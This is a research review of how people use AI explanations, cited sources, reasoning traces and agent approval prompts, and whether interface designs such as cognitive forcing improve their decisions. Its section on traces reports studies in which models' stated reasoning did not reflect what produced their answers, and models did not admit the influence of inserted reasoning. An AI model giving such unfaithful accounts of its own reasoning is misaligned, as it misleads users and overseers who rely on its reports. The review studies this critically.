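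A further trial could separate these causes by showing some dispatchers only the alert and others the alert with the caller's words that triggered it, such as "he's gone blue". If the lack of a reason was the main obstacle, dispatchers who saw those words should act on more of the correct alerts and dismiss more of the false ones. If they acted on more of both, the words would only have made the tool more persuasive.

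## How do people use explanations in chatbots, search and recommendations?

Evidence from working hospitals is scarce, but researchers have counted some of the clicks people make in search engines and chatbots. These products offer several kinds of explanation. If a traveller asks a chatbot whether she can get a refund on a train ticket and it says yes, links under the answer may lead to the rail company's terms, and a line above it may expand into a reasoning trace or a summary of one. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT typically uses this kind of drop-down. If she then asks an AI agent to cancel the ticket, it may list its planned steps and wait for her approval. Recommendations usually come with shorter notes, such as a label under a film that mentions what she watched.

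### How often do people click on sources?

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install an app that tracked the websites they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
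| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

A shortage of links can't explain the 1% click rate, since 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. The rate is approximate because Pew reran the searches in April to find out what each summary contained, and the summaries could have changed by then. Pew also collected only the first three cited links, so it would have missed clicks on any later ones. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade publication, reports that Google's executives don't believe click studies like this one, and complains that Google won't share its own data.

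The gap between 8% and 15% is weaker evidence that summaries discourage clicking than it seems, because the pages with summaries and those without came from different kinds of searches. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks a question may want a single fact and not need to visit a website.

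Pew's percentages combine all topics, so it is also hard to tell how many of the missing clicks mattered. A person who looks up the height of a mountain loses little if the summary is wrong, so by the rule for checking described earlier, she should rarely open a source. It would be more worrying if people clicked just as rarely when looking up a drug dose.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, gave people a stronger reason to check. They asked 394 Americans to write a short essay with help from a chatbot on a controversial question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and told them to find credible and accurate information. One group saw no sources, while the others saw them in one of four layouts. The researchers logged each time a participant hovered over a source or clicked it.

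| Layout | Average hovers per person |
| --- | --- |
| Full list below each answer | 26.7 |
| Sidebar next to the text | 24.0 |
| Card that appears when the pointer is over a citation | 5.2 |
| List that the user must expand | 3.8 |

Most participants never clicked through to a source, even though each had at least four exchanges with the chatbot. Average clicks per person were highest with the expandable list (0.85) and lowest with the pop-up cards (0.32). The cards showed the title, the website and a snippet, which may have been enough for people to judge whether a site looked respectable. A snippet is less likely to show whether the page supports the claim. The high hover counts are also ambiguous, because a pointer will cross large cards by accident as someone scrolls.

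Sources may persuade people who don't open them. Participants who saw sources in a sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the claims in their topic than those who saw no sources. He and Liu made 36 comparisons, testing four layouts against the no-source version on nine outcomes. About two would look significant by chance alone, so another experiment should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

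### Do sources and explanations help people catch wrong answers?

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both clicks and decisions. Each of the 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw a response from an invented language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Participants didn't know how often it was right and got no feedback. A response could include a paragraph of supporting detail, three links, both or neither.

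| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

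The best combination depends on how often the model is right. In the experiment, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. Now imagine that Theta had been right 90% of the time and that people had reacted to each kind of response in the same way:

sources alone: 0.9 × 73.4% + 0.1 × 31.8% = 69.2% correct

sources and explanation: 0.9 × 79.9% + 0.1 × 23.1% = 74.2% correct

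The explanation would then help overall, although people would still accept more of the model's errors. (This is only a rough guide, since people might treat a more accurate model differently.)

Participants clicked on a link in about 26% of the cases when links were available. Individuals varied widely, with 189 of the 308 never clicking and 45 clicking every time. In a smaller study by the same researchers, the click rate was 64% among 16 people who thought aloud while using ChatGPT. Pew found a click rate of 1% in everyday searches. Participants in the experiment had hard questions and could not search elsewhere, and those in the smaller study also had a researcher listening to them. Laboratory click rates are therefore a poor guide to what people do at home.

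When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click any. Clicking may have helped, or the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Still, 63% of those who clicked gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages tended to be accurate. They may have opened a page that didn't cover the point, or missed the relevant line while skimming.

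Explanations can also make people less inclined to look further. When Theta gave a wrong answer with nothing added, 65.3% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when the answer came with an explanation. Participants also clicked on sources slightly less when there was an explanation, but that difference could be due to chance.

Some participants seem to have read the explanations closely enough to notice contradictions. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answered yes to a question about Brazil's share of the continent's population, then gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers with explanations. Because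 there were only three such questions, part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

People who become more sceptical of a language model may not act on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for questions about academic research that set out the evidence claim by claim. Its 26 participants trusted the language model less than they did with an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on the model significantly less. Several participants made few edits in the time they had, so some may have doubted the text without having time to correct it.

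### Do people open reasoning traces?

Evidence about traces is more limited. The studies described here either asked people about their habits or showed them a trace, and none counted how often users chose to expand one.

Until recently, many chatbot users would have had few reasoning traces to open. In August 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said that the share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers (quoted in Willison, 2025). These figures are more than a year old, but they show why researchers should compare the number of traces opened with the number of answers that came with one.

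In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine people said they reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often. But the researchers had recruited experienced users of reasoning models, so this is weak evidence about the public. Participants in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), who tried a tool for exploring and editing a model's reasoning, were more divided. Some saw no need to look at the steps, but most predicted that they would want to double-check the reasoning if they were asking for advice for themselves.

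Fernandes and colleagues tested how people respond to seeing an AI's reasoning trace. They gave 559 people ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and the third saw the full trace first and had to press a button to reveal the answer. The AI's answers were wrong on five of the ten problems.

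People with summaries trusted the AI more than those who saw only answers, and found it more pleasant to use, but solved no more problems. People with full traces solved fewer, though the length of the traces may not be the reason, because this group also used a different model and had the extra button. All three groups greatly overestimated their scores, and the group with full traces overestimated the most.

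The experiment by Chen and colleagues on private information shows that a trace can have a large effect. Participants judged job candidates from ratings of education and experience. In the second half, they also saw a rating for personality fit, which the researchers told them the AI didn't have.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI in the second half | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
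| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People agreed with the AI about equally often whether they saw the extensive version, which set out three lines of reasoning, or the brief version, which gave only the first. This may be because few people read beyond the beginning. The text appeared word by word to encourage reading, but at 20 words per second, several times faster than most people read. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which tracked gaze and pointer movements, found that people generally paid most attention to the early part of a chatbot's response. Alternatively, people may have read everything and found the extra reasoning no more convincing.

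Reading a trace helps only if people notice what is wrong with it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who missed an error in a model's reasoning trusted the model almost as much as people did when the reasoning was sound. Participants' trust depended most on how much they agreed with the answer. Agreement may have made people read less carefully, as it seems to have done in the drop-out study, or missing the error may have led them to agree.

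### Why a trace is different from a source

A model's reasoning trace may leave out what actually produced the answer, even though it looks like a record of how the model got there. Fernandes and colleagues cite several studies in which a model's written reasoning differed from the computation behind its output. Traces can still affect answers, and *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that inserting a piece of reasoning into a trace reliably changed the final output. When the researchers asked the models why an expected item was missing from their answers, the models did not acknowledge the influence of the inserted reasoning. A user who asks a chatbot to explain itself afterwards may therefore get a different reason from the one that shaped the answer.

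Some of the "thinking" that chatbots display is closer to a statement of good intentions than to reasoning. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a bad habit or a difficult feeling with a chatbot. For five seconds before its reply, some participants saw a pane with text about expertise, such as "I aim to provide the user with expert guidance", while others saw text about empathy or no text. The researchers used the same prompts to generate everyone's advice, but participants described the chatbot as warmer when the pane was about empathy and more competent when it was about expertise.

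Users can easily mistake a chatbot's explanation of its answer for a description of how the model works. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses described more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

A source instead helps people check the answer itself, however the chatbot produced it. If the traveller opens the rail company's terms and finds that refunds end at departure, she knows that the chatbot's answer was wrong for her. Kim and colleagues took the explanations in their experiment from ChatGPT and the links from a different product, Perplexity. The linked pages had played no part in producing those explanations, but sources still reduced agreement with wrong answers.

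A trace can help in a similar way when it contains something the user can check. If it includes the assumption that the traveller's ticket is flexible, and she knows it isn't, she has found the mistake. But a trace with no visible mistakes doesn't prove the answer is right, and she would still need to check the ticket's terms. Links can be unreliable too. Kim and colleagues cite research in which AI search engines frequently made statements that the linked sources didn't support, and users can't identify those statements without opening the links.

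*Visible Reasoning* (2026) tested an interface for investigating what influenced an answer without relying on the model's own account. It ranked pieces of evidence by their estimated influence, and users could exclude one and ask again. Several did so unprompted. In one scenario, removing a social media profile changed the career advice from policy to quantitative jobs. This suggests that the profile mattered, but language models can give different answers to the same question, so a careful user would repeat both versions a few times. Although 46 of the 50 participants rated the ranked evidence as helpful, their ratings don't show that they would use it regularly.

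### What people say they want from search and social media

Interviews can show why people want explanations, which click counts can't, but they record what people say they prefer rather than what they do. Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*, interviewed 12 Americans without a technical background. The participants questioned search results that were irrelevant or inappropriate, came from unknown sources or didn't seem to deserve a top ranking. They mostly wanted explanations for complex or important searches, such as medical ones, and for products or places they would deal with in person. This suggests that a search with a single clear answer, such as a museum's opening hours, hardly needs one. The participants found Google's existing explanations too obvious.

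Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who spent at least two hours a day on Facebook. Participants mainly wanted explanations when the site recommended something unfamiliar, and they wanted to know how the site used their personal data. *Notion of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Haque, Islam and Mikalef, 2023) reports on earlier focus groups about shopping, housing and film recommendations. Participants in those groups wanted a short explanation in plain language, with more detail on demand.

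These answers fit the older idea that people ask for an explanation when something looks wrong. However, most of the Facebook users had never seen the kind of explanation they were describing. Some of the people Juneja and colleagues interviewed had trouble with the concept, and interviewers had to supply examples. People who have just heard about a helpful feature may well say they would use it.

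Search companies could test these stated preferences against their logs. If people act on their preferences, they should open sources and "why this result" notes more often for medical questions and unfamiliar websites than for questions about opening hours. If the rate is about 1% in all these cases, people in the interviews were describing what they approve of rather than what they do.

### Do people read an agent's reasons before approving an action?

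The agent might ask the traveller to approve cancelling her ticket, explaining that the fare rules allow a full refund. She can approve at once, read the explanation first, or open the fare rules. None of the studies above observed anyone making this choice, so applying their results to agents is partly guesswork.

Data on how often users approve an agent's requests would need careful interpretation. A 95% approval rate could mean that users approve without reading, or that the agent proposes sensible actions. The time users take to approve is a little more informative. Most people take about ten seconds to read a 40-word explanation, so someone who approves after one second can't have read it all.

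Skipping the reason is often sensible. If the traveller thinks the agent is wrong 1% of the time and that reading would expose half of its errors, reading the reason for cancelling a £60 ticket has an expected benefit of 0.01 × 0.5 × £60, or 30p. For an action that would cost her £1 to put right, the benefit is half a penny, and few people would spend ten seconds reading for that. But both requests may come with the same button, so after approving fifty harmless steps, she may press it before she notices that the next one is the cancellation.

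The stated reason also has the same weakness as a reasoning trace, because the agent produced it. She can at least compare "The fare rules allow a full refund" with the rules, whereas "This seemed the best option" gives her nothing to check. Even so, the second reason could make her more likely to approve if people respond to it as Chen and colleagues' participants did to the AI's reasoning.

Researchers could check whether people read these reasons by using test accounts with no real money. Occasionally, the agent would propose cancelling Friday's ticket but give a reason that applied only to Thursday's. Other participants would see the same proposal with a reason that applied to Friday's. If both groups approved it equally often, participants probably weren't reading the reasons.

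## Can design get people to read explanations, and do they then decide better?

A designer who wants the traveller to read the agent's reason for cancelling her ticket could keep the approve button inactive for ten seconds. She might read the reason, or she might just wait. If she reads it, she may find it convincing and approve a cancellation that she later regrets. The delay could also prevent that mistake even if she doesn't read the reason, by giving her time to remember that she needs the ticket. So a design can lead to more reading or better decisions without doing both.

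### Automatic display and explanation on request

Users don't have to ask for an explanation that opens automatically. But the effect of opening it automatically can soon wear off, as it did in the tutoring experiment by Bahel and colleagues.

Showing explanations automatically doesn't reliably improve decisions either. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people helped by AI performed about equally well with and without explanations. That average may include some explanations that helped and others that misled.

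A button interrupts people less, but they see the explanation only if they want to press it. Designers can at least make pressing it easy, since Mao's participants requested more of the same material when it was available through a link. Some designers also put the AI's recommendation behind the button to make people start on the problem themselves.

### Making people think before they accept

Hiding the recommendation is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they can accept an output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to pause or rule out an alternative before making a diagnosis.

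Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 online participants and a simulated AI. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, its suggestions and explanation appeared straight away. The forcing designs worked in three ways:

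- people clicked a button to see the suggestions and explanation
- people gave their own answer first and could then change it
- people waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image

The results for the ingredient to remove were:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
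| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's errors than people with no AI. It also made almost no difference to accuracy across all the meals. The reason becomes clearer if we work out how people did when the AI was right, which was true of three-quarters of the meals:

ordinary designs: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72% right

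forcing designs: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67% right

Forcing gained 19 points on a quarter of the meals and lost about 5 on the rest, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. (The 5-point loss is a rough estimate from rounded averages.)

The experiment measured decisions and opinions but did not measure reading. People who answered first may have read the explanation more carefully, or they may just have become attached to their own answer. The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and whenever the AI was wrong, the ingredient with the most carbohydrate was missing from the list. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have found the mistake, yet only 8% of answers in the ordinary designs were right.

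Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64). They were also slightly less keen to use them often, but that difference could be due to chance. The stronger evidence of dislike is that people did best when the AI was wrong with the designs they liked and trusted least. This correlation doesn't prove that forcing caused the dislike, because someone who distrusts an AI for any reason will follow fewer of its errors.

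People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from forcing. Their over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Over-reliance among other participants fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop could be due to chance. Only the people who enjoy demanding thought clearly preferred the ordinary designs. A company that chose its interface by asking users what they liked could therefore leave out forcing for the users it helps most.

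Later tests of forcing have had mixed results. In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering first limited over-reliance among timed puzzle-solvers. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

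In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants read a conversation and a document, then wrote a reply based on them. Those who had to write their own reply before seeing the AI's used less of the AI's text. But this did not offset the harm to their replies when the AI had made things up. Writing a first draft doesn't make people recheck the document, which they need to do to find an invented detail.

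The type of question people have to answer also matters. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan. Others had to answer what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both seemed no better and may have been worse. Yet participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so their opinions would again have been a poor guide to choosing a design.

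### Leaving out the recommendation

A more drastic design gives people the explanation but no recommendation, so they can't accept one without thinking. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) compared this design with more familiar ones in a series of experiments. Participants saw two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. The explanation stated the one fact each question depended on, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat".

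Each fact came up in three questions, and the AI helped only with the second. Better answers to the second question showed an immediate benefit, and better answers to the third showed learning. Learning is a useful indirect test of whether people read the explanations, because they can't learn from text they haven't taken in.

Gajos and Mamykina measured improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement. Someone who went from 50% right to 75% would score (75 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.5.

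| What the AI showed | Improvement with help | Improvement afterwards | Improvement afterwards in the comparison condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Both, after the person's own answer | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

People in the comparison condition had no AI help and were told only whether their answers were right. People who saw AI recommendations with explanations made better choices than this group but learned no more, even when they answered before seeing the recommendation. People who saw an explanation without a recommendation both chose better and learned more, and a second experiment with new participants confirmed this.

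People could learn from the explanations. When they received the same sentences as feedback on their own answers, they improved by 0.32 to 0.35 on the later question. So the recommendation probably led people to ignore an explanation they would otherwise have used. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may reduce over-reliance because people think harder about what they already know, without combining it with the AI's information.

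This is some of the best evidence that a design can get people to take in an explanation, but the test conditions were favourable. The explanation was a single sentence, and in the explanation-only design, green arrows pointed to it. The AI was also always right. If it had wrongly stated that avocados contain little fat, people who read carefully could have chosen the wrong meal and remembered the false fact.

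It would also be harder to leave out the recommendation in the emergency department. The doctor would see that the patient was breathing fast and needed increasing amounts of oxygen, but she would not see a score. She would have to weigh these factors herself, which the score was meant to spare her. Evaluative AI, the subject of *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), similarly gives users evidence about the options and leaves the choice to them. The paper notes that people who see the AI's answer first decide faster and feel more confident, which makes designs that withhold it less attractive to users.

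One compromise is to show only part of the explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected short texts. They were given a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions. But *AI Watchdog* reports that, in research on partial solutions, showing the complete solution worked even better. When a full explanation is easy to check, hiding part of it may just make checking harder.

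### Shorter explanations, shown only when needed

Instead of making people work harder, a designer can ask less of them. *Less or More* tested this in 2025 with 44 people and a simulated smartwatch. Participants watched 30-second videos filmed from someone's point of view and imagined that they were that person. An AI then recommended something to do on a device, such as opening a running playlist, and they accepted or dismissed it. Everyone tried four versions:

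| Explanation on the watch | Extra time per choice, compared with no explanation |
| --- | --- |
| None | – |
| Ordinary sentences, always on | 4.6 seconds |
| Four short labels (goal, activity, object and location), always on | 1.9 seconds |
| The same labels, shown automatically only when the AI's confidence was low | 2.7 seconds |

In the last version, users could press a button to see the labels when the AI was confident. This adaptive display saved no time over showing the labels every time, even though it should spare people from reading them when the AI is probably right. Participants were also less satisfied with the AI, by 0.43 points on a 7-point scale. Thirty of the 44 complained about the extra effort of using the display, although 15 found it quick and easy. Four labels take so little time to read that pressing a button to reveal them may be more trouble than ignoring them. A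 button could be more useful for hiding a page of reasoning.

People accepted about 7 percentage points more recommendations when the labels were always on than when there was no explanation. The study did not measure whether accepting was the right choice, so we can't tell whether they decided better. Participants liked having more detail and were somewhat less satisfied with the short labels than with full sentences.

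Another weakness of adaptive display is that it depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it is likely to be wrong. If the AI were confident but wrong, the explanation would stay closed when the user most needed it. In a small check of 27 videos, the system's confidence had a correlation of 0.56 with human judgments of how likely its recommendations were to be correct, which is useful but far from perfect.

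### Sending people back to the evidence

In their chest X-ray experiment, Han and colleagues tried to get people to check the evidence rather than the AI's reasoning. The 56 participants ranged from medical students to senior physicians. Each judged whether 24 X-rays showed pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The AI's advice was wrong for 6 of the X-rays. Half the participants had the "View evidence" button. In each half, some read background notes that stressed the danger of a mistake, while others read notes describing a routine check.

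The card behind the button listed signs to look for, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung, but gave no diagnosis or confidence score, so it was of little use unless the reader went back to the image. When the AI was wrong, participants with the button moved their gaze between its advice and the X-ray 8.5 times per image, compared with 6.0 times for those without the button. The difference was smaller when the AI was right. Participants with the button also switched slightly more often per second, so the extra switching wasn't only a result of taking longer.

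The effect on decisions is less certain. People with the button rejected 56.5% of the wrong advice, compared with 51.2% for those without it. Each group had 28 people who each saw 6 errors, so the difference was about 95 rejections versus 86. Han and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better diagnosis. Even with the button, people accepted more than four in ten wrong recommendations. The comparison group had no explanation, so the experiment can't show whether pointing to evidence works better than an ordinary list of factors.

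### Do explanations help only when people can check the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Its standard for success is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

To see why verification matters, imagine an AI that identifies what is in a picture and is right only 10% of the time. If a person can always tell when it is right, she can accept those answers and do the rest herself. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would then reach:

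0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%

Even a poor AI can help slightly if its answers are easy to check, but a user who couldn't check them would do better to ignore it.

A feature ranking rarely allows this kind of check, because it describes how the AI reached its answer. If the AI is wrong for a plausible reason, the user sees no problem. A user who notices a bad reason may reject an answer that is correct. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation saves her no time. By the same argument, an explanation doesn't need to be faithful to the AI's computation, since even a reason the AI made up afterwards could help if the user can check it.

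Fok and Weld reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's output, people and AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanation.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The successes also came from tasks with definite answers, such as mazes and trivia questions, so the type of task may have mattered as much as the explanation. The maze studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues provide stronger support because they kept the task the same and made the route easier or harder to follow.

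Other results suggest that people can miss errors even when they have a way to check the answer. Anyone who compared the meal photographs in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with the AI's list could see every error, but few people in the ordinary designs found the right ingredient. Noticing that something is missing is harder than noticing a line that goes through a wall. The X-ray card also gave people a way to check, but they needed the skill to interpret what they saw. Fok and Weld accept that verification depends on the user's knowledge of the task.

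Verification may not always be necessary. In the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, highlighting the facts that people tended to overlook made their estimates more accurate, although nobody could verify a price from the highlighting. The sentence about avocados also helped people who had no AI answer to verify. These results show that an explanation can help by supplying something the user didn't know or hadn't considered. Neither refutes Fok and Weld's claim, which concerns AI recommendations and a higher standard than improvement.

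The argument is harder to make for private information. In the earlier loan example, the explanation was worth reading, but the officer could learn from it only whether the AI's main reason was weak in the applicant's case, not whether he would repay.

Fok and Weld give a similar example of a camera whose automatic exposure often fails in snow. An experienced photographer overrides it in snow without needing an explanation, because she already knows how the camera fails. But the loan officer doesn't know which fact the AI relied on until she reads the explanation. Her case fits their theory only if verification includes testing the AI's reason against what the user knows, as well as testing the answer.

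People often don't connect an explanation to their own knowledge without help. Chan's participants valued the explanation more only after a guide showed them how they might use it, and participants in Chen and colleagues' study used less of their own knowledge after seeing the AI's reasoning. A better design might turn the explanation into a question. For example, an emergency doctor could see "Was the patient resting when the nurse counted his breaths?" instead of "breathing rate: 28". The prompts about assumptions that Ghosh and colleagues tested come closest to this, because a user's private information often matters most where the AI makes an assumption. To test the design directly, researchers could give people a relevant fact that the AI lacks, then compare the question with an ordinary feature ranking.

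### Who should pay for the checking?

Every design that makes people check takes time, and most of that time is spent on outputs that were right. If the doctor sees 100 patients and the AI is right about 95 of them, a 30-second wait for each patient adds 50 minutes, 47.5 of them for patients the AI was right about. Even the short labels on the smartwatch would add about three minutes to 100 choices.

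Checking can also make people reject good advice. If forcing has the same effects on the doctor as it had in the meal experiment, she will get about one more of the AI's 5 errors right (19% of 5) but about five fewer of its 95 correct outputs (5% of 95). When both kinds of mistake do equal harm, forcing breaks even only if

p × 19 = (1 − p) × 5

where p is the share of outputs that are wrong. This gives a p of about 21%. If accepting an error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a correct output, the break-even share falls to about 2.6%. These figures come from one experiment with photographs of food, so they are no guide to what a hospital should do. But they show why a design that helps with an unreliable AI could do harm with a better one, and why the stakes matter as much as the error rate.

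Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only in the small fraction of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would save time and might limit fatigue. Their participants spent about 15 minutes on the study, which is too short to show what happens when someone answers the same prompt every day. The doctor might start typing a single letter to get past it. Selective forcing also has the same weakness as adaptive display, because someone has to predict which outputs are doubtful.

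The person who checks an AI's output often gains little from doing so. A doctor who reads the explanation may protect her patient from harm, but the time it takes can count against her if the hospital judges her by how many patients she sees. A hospital that wants doctors to read explanations should allow time for it in their workload. If it makes reading them compulsory without allowing that time, the main effect is to make doctors responsible for errors they had no time to find.

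Developers should also share the burden, since they can correct a recurring fault once for everybody. If a score treats every breathing rate as a resting rate, they can change the form so that nurses record whether the patient has just been walking. This takes less effort than having every doctor discover the fault from the explanations. Doctors could then concentrate on facts that aren't recorded on any form.
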